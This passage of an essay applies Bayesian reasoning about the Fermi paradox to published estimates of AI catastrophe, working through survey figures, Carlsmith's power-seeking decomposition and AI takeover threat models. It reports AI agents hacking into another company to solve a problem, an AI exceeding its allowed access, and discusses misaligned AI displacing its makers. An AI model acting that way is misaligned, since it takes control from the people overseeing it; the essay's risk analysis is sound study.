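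How much we could infer about the radio civilization's fate would depend on its age. If it were as young as ours, it might still destroy itself or expand. If it had been transmitting for ten million years, it would be an example of survival without expansion, and the probability of quiet AI failure would fall to about 22 percent. We should be careful about generalizing from one such example, because civilizations that transmit for longer are easier to find. We would also want to know who was transmitting, because an AI that had displaced its makers but not expanded could also send radio signals.

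**The ruins of an extinct civilization** could help us choose among the quiet outcomes, which no amount of silence can do. Verendel and Häggström give such a discovery the probability rs(1 − q), so it favors a high r and s and a low q. The cause of the extinction would matter even more to us. If AI had destroyed the builders without spreading, the probability of AI catastrophe in the example would rise to 50 percent, and if they had died in a war, it would fall to 28 percent. These changes are large because the prior contains only one imaginary case of each outcome, so a single real case doubles the weight of whatever killed the builders. The cause might be hard to determine, though. For example, a plague designed with the help of AI could leave the same remains as any other plague.

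**A galaxy visibly taken over** would show that expansion is possible. If one of the ten civilizations expanded and the other nine did not, as in the last row of the table, the average value of q rises from 13 percent to 20 percent. In practice, we would not know how many civilizations in that part of the universe had failed to expand, so we could not tell from the discovery alone whether it came from a few civilizations that usually expand or a great many that almost never do.

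Finding a galaxy that glowed in the infrared from waste heat also would not show whether the AI responsible had been aligned, because an AI that had killed its makers would give off the same heat as one that served them. The discovery would make misaligned expansion and every other kind more likely by the same factor, so their relative probabilities would not change.

To learn more, astronomers would have to find out what the energy was for. Living planets left alone might suggest that the makers had survived, but a misaligned AI could also have some use for such planets. A galaxy of nothing but computers might suggest that the makers were gone, but they could have moved their own minds into the computers. Even a message saying that the makers were alive would prove little, since an AI that had replaced them could send the same one.

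## Which AI risk estimates should change, and by how much?

A discovery on another planet could show us what usually happens to civilizations at our stage. It would change our estimate of the danger from our own AI only if we resemble those civilizations in the ways that matter.

### From their fate to ours

Alien AI would very likely resemble ours in some ways, because physics is the same everywhere, software is easy to copy on any planet, and extra energy helps with almost any goal. Alien engineers could also find it just as hard as we do to give a machine exactly the goals they intended. But their instincts and politics might be nothing like ours, and the number of groups racing to build AI might be very different too.

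Suppose for now that the resemblance is complete. We think a civilization at our stage has a 50 percent chance of leading to visible expansion, and then learn that ten others existed and none expanded. How far the estimate should fall depends on how firmly we held it. The *Beta distribution*, which is the Dirichlet prior for just two outcomes, lets us express this. Beta(a, b) stands for a imaginary civilizations that expanded and b that did not, so after M real ones that did not,

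estimate = a / (a + b + M).

| Prior | M = 0 | M = 10 | M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), loosely held | 50% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Beta(50, 50), firmly held | 50% | 45% | 4.5% |

The estimate halves when M, the number of silent neighbors, equals a + b. Two silent neighbors therefore halve the loose estimate, but halving the firm one, Beta(50, 50), takes a hundred. Nobody has observed a hundred civilizations, so confidence that firm would have to come from theory or from experiments whose results should hold on any planet.

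If we doubt the resemblance, the loose estimate should fall less. If our prospects are equally likely to follow the same general tendency as the neighbors' or to be unrelated to them, the estimate falls to 29 percent, halfway between 8 and 50. More silence can't help us judge the resemblance, because the neighbors would be equally quiet whether or not we were like them. If we are sure of the resemblance but give only even odds that the ten neighbors existed, the estimate falls to 46.5 percent.

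Evidence about our own AI can also outweigh the general tendency. With the loose prior, ten silent neighbors leave the odds of expansion at 1 to 11. A finding about our own systems would bring those odds back to even if it were eleven times as likely in a civilization that will expand as in one that won't.

Evidence that strong is hard to find. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company this summer to solve a problem. That is a good reason to worry about losing control. But if every civilization that builds AI has accidents like this, including those that never expand, the Bayes factor for expansion is 1. We have never watched another civilization build AI, so we don't know how common such accidents are. Breaking into a computer network is also weak evidence about whether an AI would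 leave the solar system.

### Losing control and leaving home

Most published estimates of AI catastrophe cover what happens to people but not what the AI does afterwards. If p is the chance that a civilization loses control to AI, and e is the chance that the AI then expands visibly, the chance of visible expansion is p × e, assuming for simplicity that nothing else ever expands.

Suppose experiments have made us fairly confident that p is around 50 percent, with a Beta(50, 50) prior, but we know so little about e that we consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After ten silent neighbors, our mean estimate of e falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent, while our mean estimate of p falls only to 49.5 percent. After a thousand, the estimate for e is down to about 0.2 percent, and the estimate for p is still about 49.5 percent.

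As with the origin of life, the update falls mainly on what we know least about, in this case how an AI would behave after taking over. Someone can therefore keep a high estimate of AI takeover even if the galaxy is silent and has many civilizations, as long as they accept that the AI would probably not spread to other stars.

This protection disappears if we are certain that any AI that takes over would expand. Then e is fixed at 1, and the whole update applies to p, which falls to 45 percent after ten silent neighbors and 4.5 percent after a thousand, as in the Beta table.

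### Estimates about space

The estimates that should change most are those about space, such as the chance that an AI catastrophe leaves behind a successor that expands into space. Surveys of AI risk usually cover deaths or loss of power, so estimating this chance also requires a judgment about the AI's goals.

There are more direct estimates of the chance that anything from Earth will ever expand. The Twitter poll by one of the loud-aliens authors gave a median of about 40 percent. If we give that figure the weight of five imaginary cases, as in the five-outcome examples, ten silent neighbors reduce it to 13 percent. Hanson's 1998 figure of better than one in a thousand was a minimum. Ten silent neighbors would hardly change an estimate that low, and it would take something like a thousand to reduce it much.

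### Estimates of AI catastrophe

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. Its lead author, Katja Grace, published the argument about AI and the filter in 2010. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a question from that survey asking for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline and doesn't mention space. It covers an AI that fills the galaxy, an AI that rules the Earth and stays there, and a plague designed with AI's help.

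AI Impacts' newest results are in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group published them in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. The median answer to the general question was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Only about one in ten invitees responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

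Whether the silence should raise or lower the 10 percent depends on what the respondents were imagining. Suppose the chance of expansion of any kind starts at 40 percent, and again use a total weight of five imaginary cases. After ten silent neighbors, the 10 percent becomes:

- 3.3 percent, if every AI catastrophe leaves an expanding successor
- 8.9 percent, if half of them do
- 14.4 percent, if none of them do

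The break-even point is 40 percent, the same as the overall chance of expansion. In this model, the silence lowers the estimate of total AI risk only if expansion is more likely after an AI catastrophe than it is overall. Someone who thinks that surviving humans would probably settle the stars, but that a misaligned AI probably wouldn't, should become more worried about AI.

These shifts are small compared with the disagreement among the researchers. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1, 10, and 25 percent. The wording of the question also affects the answers. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how they were asked.

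In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave widely quoted estimates of about one in ten for the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and about one in six for one from any cause. He defines existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so his figure for AI includes quiet failures. If half of the AI catastrophes he had in mind would lead to expansion, ten silent neighbors would reduce AI's share of the total risk from 60 percent to about 48 percent.

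But Ord had already co-written *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* when he published the book, so his estimates may already allow for the silence. Adjusting them for it could count the same evidence twice. The same applies to every published estimate, since everyone who made one knew that the sky was quiet. The adjustment is for people who had not thought about what that implied.

Joe Carlsmith's estimate is easier to take apart. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he multiplied six probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

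| Condition, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan, act strategically, and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
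| They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. None of his six conditions requires the AI to leave Earth. To estimate the chance of an *expansionary* catastrophe, we would have to add a seventh condition, that the AI then spreads visibly through space. We can study the first six through computers, companies, and the behavior of AI systems, but we have almost no evidence about the seventh. It corresponds to e in the earlier calculation, so most of the update should be to its probability.

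### AI's share of the danger

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts and of forecasters with strong track records. In May and June 2026 it asked them about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probabilities for such a catastrophe with AI as the cause:

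| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. AI's share was roughly 30 percent under slow progress.

The silence of the sky bears only on disasters that permanently prevent expansion or leave something else to expand in humanity's place. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could rebuild and might settle other stars a few thousand years late, a negligible delay on the timescale of the galaxy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the collapse of civilization and literal extinction. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so some could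 survive a collapse.

Suppose that none of the disasters in the forecast would allow a recovery, which gives the largest plausible effect. If half of the AI catastrophes led to expansion, ten silent neighbors would reduce AI's share of the risk from 67 percent to 55. If all of them did, it would fall to 32 percent, and if none did, it would stay at 67. The silence can never raise AI's share in this model, because non-AI catastrophes never produce machines that expand into space.

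But the forecast depends much more on the pace of AI. The forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Forecasters will probably learn more from watching AI develop for a few years than from anything they could infer from the empty sky.

### Forecasts for the next few years

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger supported him and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) describes Hubinger as Anthropic's head of alignment. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a broader claim but gave no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*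 (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The silence should barely change these forecasts. A civilization that lost control of its AI ten years after reaching our stage would look the same from here as one that lost control after three hundred years, so we can't infer which decade is dangerous, however many civilizations are silent. The forecasts also leave open whether the AI would expand, so uncertainty about e further limits how much the silence should change them. If we are about as confident in a 10 percent risk of takeover as in the earlier 50 percent, ten silent neighbors lower it only to about 9.6 percent.

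The forecasts could still be wrong. Klainerman points out that existing systems can propose and test changes to their own code, but that this alone does not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Objections like this should change near-term forecasts because they concern machines we can examine.

The silence of the sky has even less bearing on forecasts of smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Any civilization in the galaxy could have had such a disaster and then either expanded or stayed home, so the silence doesn't show how common these disasters are.

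### The estimates side by side

In the table, "common" means ten neighbors certainly existed, all of them stayed silent, and we fully resemble them. The table assumes that half of AI catastrophes lead to expansion unless a row gives a different share. "Rare" means we expected only 0.01 neighbors, which makes every change smaller than a tenth of a percentage point. The first row uses half of the AI Impacts median as an illustration.

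| Estimate | Includes quiet failure? | If civilizations are common | If they are rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe with an expanding successor, 5% | No | Falls to about 2% | Stays at 5% |
| Life or AI from Earth ever expands visibly, 40% (Twitter poll) | No | Falls to about 13% | Stays at 40% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI, 10% (AI Impacts) | Yes | Falls to about 9%, but anything from 3% to 14% for other shares of expansion | Stays at 10% |
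| Existential catastrophe from AI within a century, 10% (Ord) | Yes | Falls to about 9%, unless he already allowed for the silence | Stays at 10% |
| Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, above 10% (Carlsmith) | Yes | Falls by about a tenth of its value or less | No real change |
| AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 after rapid progress, 10% (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes | Falls by one point or less | Stays at 10% |
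| AI's share of catastrophic risk after rapid progress, 67% (Forecasting Research Institute) | Yes | Falls to 55% at the lowest | Stays at 67% |
| Extinction from AI within a decade, above 10% (Hubinger) | Yes | Falls by less than half a point | No real change |

### Should effort move to other dangers?

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* concludes from the silence that we should worry less about AI that grows without limit and more about whatever else the Great Filter might be.

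With the expansion-heavy prior, AI catastrophe started out more than six times as likely as non-AI catastrophe, and updating on ten silent neighbors made the two about equally likely. Someone who accepts that prior and update but spends nearly everything on AI should probably shift some of that to preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hanson's refuges, which could not protect anyone from an AI that dismantled the planet, would also become more attractive.

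The case requires certainty that the neighbors existed. If the same person is only 99 percent sure, AI remains about five times as likely as everything else to cause a catastrophe. With equal weights and even odds on the neighbors, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.94, which is too small a change to justify shifting a budget. The self-indication assumption makes neighbors more plausible, but even then the total risk from AI barely changed in the ten-neighbor example.

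It is also unclear what moving effort from preventing expansionary AI to preventing quiet AI would involve. In both cases, people lose control of a powerful system on Earth and it displaces them, whether or not it would later travel to another star. Research on detecting deception in an AI, or on limiting what it can do without permission, therefore addresses both risks.

Quiet failures in which AI never takes control are different, because a terrorist could use an AI-designed virus even if the AI were perfectly obedient. Many researchers already worry about this for reasons unrelated to space. According to Portfolio, around 70 percent of respondents to the AI Impacts survey had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These answers measure concern about the next thirty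 years, not the probability of extinction.

The silence also does little to help us choose which other danger to work on. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, tries to narrow the list for intelligence agencies. He argues that poorly understood technologies such as AI deserve more attention because natural disasters are too rare, climate change is slow enough to allow a response, and nuclear weapons are hard to make and partly under control. He also doubts that the origin of life is a rare event, because this would make the Earth special. But observers arise only where life began, so our own existence is poor evidence that the Earth is typical. In addition, AI can be the filter only if it almost never produces signs that we could detect.

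His point about natural disasters is more useful. He cites a 2019 estimate that the chance of human extinction from all natural causes is below one in 14,000 per year, and probably below one in 87,000. Even at the higher figure, the chance is less than 1 percent per century. When the silence raises the probability of non-AI catastrophe in our examples, hardly any of the increase should go to asteroids and volcanoes, because we have direct evidence that they rarely kill off a species like ours.

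Other civilizations may have avoided expansionary AI by working hard to prevent it, so their success is also no reason for us to be less careful. Such efforts can't fully explain the silence, since a civilization that kept control of its AI could have expanded with its help, and none did. But some civilizations might have been careful about AI and then content to stay home.

The stakes also differ between a crowded galaxy and an empty one. If ten neighboring civilizations all stayed quiet, we probably will too, whatever we do about AI. If there were no neighbors, the outcome here could decide the future of a region that nobody else will ever reach. Someone who cares about that future should give extra weight to the empty galaxy when deciding what to work on, and in that case the silence is no reason to change the original risk estimates.

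Even the largest reductions in these estimates might not change what we should do. A commenter under Hanania's post argued that a 2 percent chance of extinction and a 17 percent chance call for very similar policies, because both are far too high and we should try to reduce either by several factors of ten. That is too simple when money is limited, since a risk eight times as large usually justifies more spending. But it is a good answer to anyone who would stop worrying if their estimate fell from 10 percent to 3 percent.

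Some useful work doesn't depend on how we divide the probability of catastrophe between AI and other causes. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some of its forecasters could hardly imagine a future catastrophe in which AI played no part, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as separate from AI. One forecaster could therefore count a pandemic as an AI catastrophe and another could count it as a non-AI one. Better air filters and faster vaccines would help in either case.
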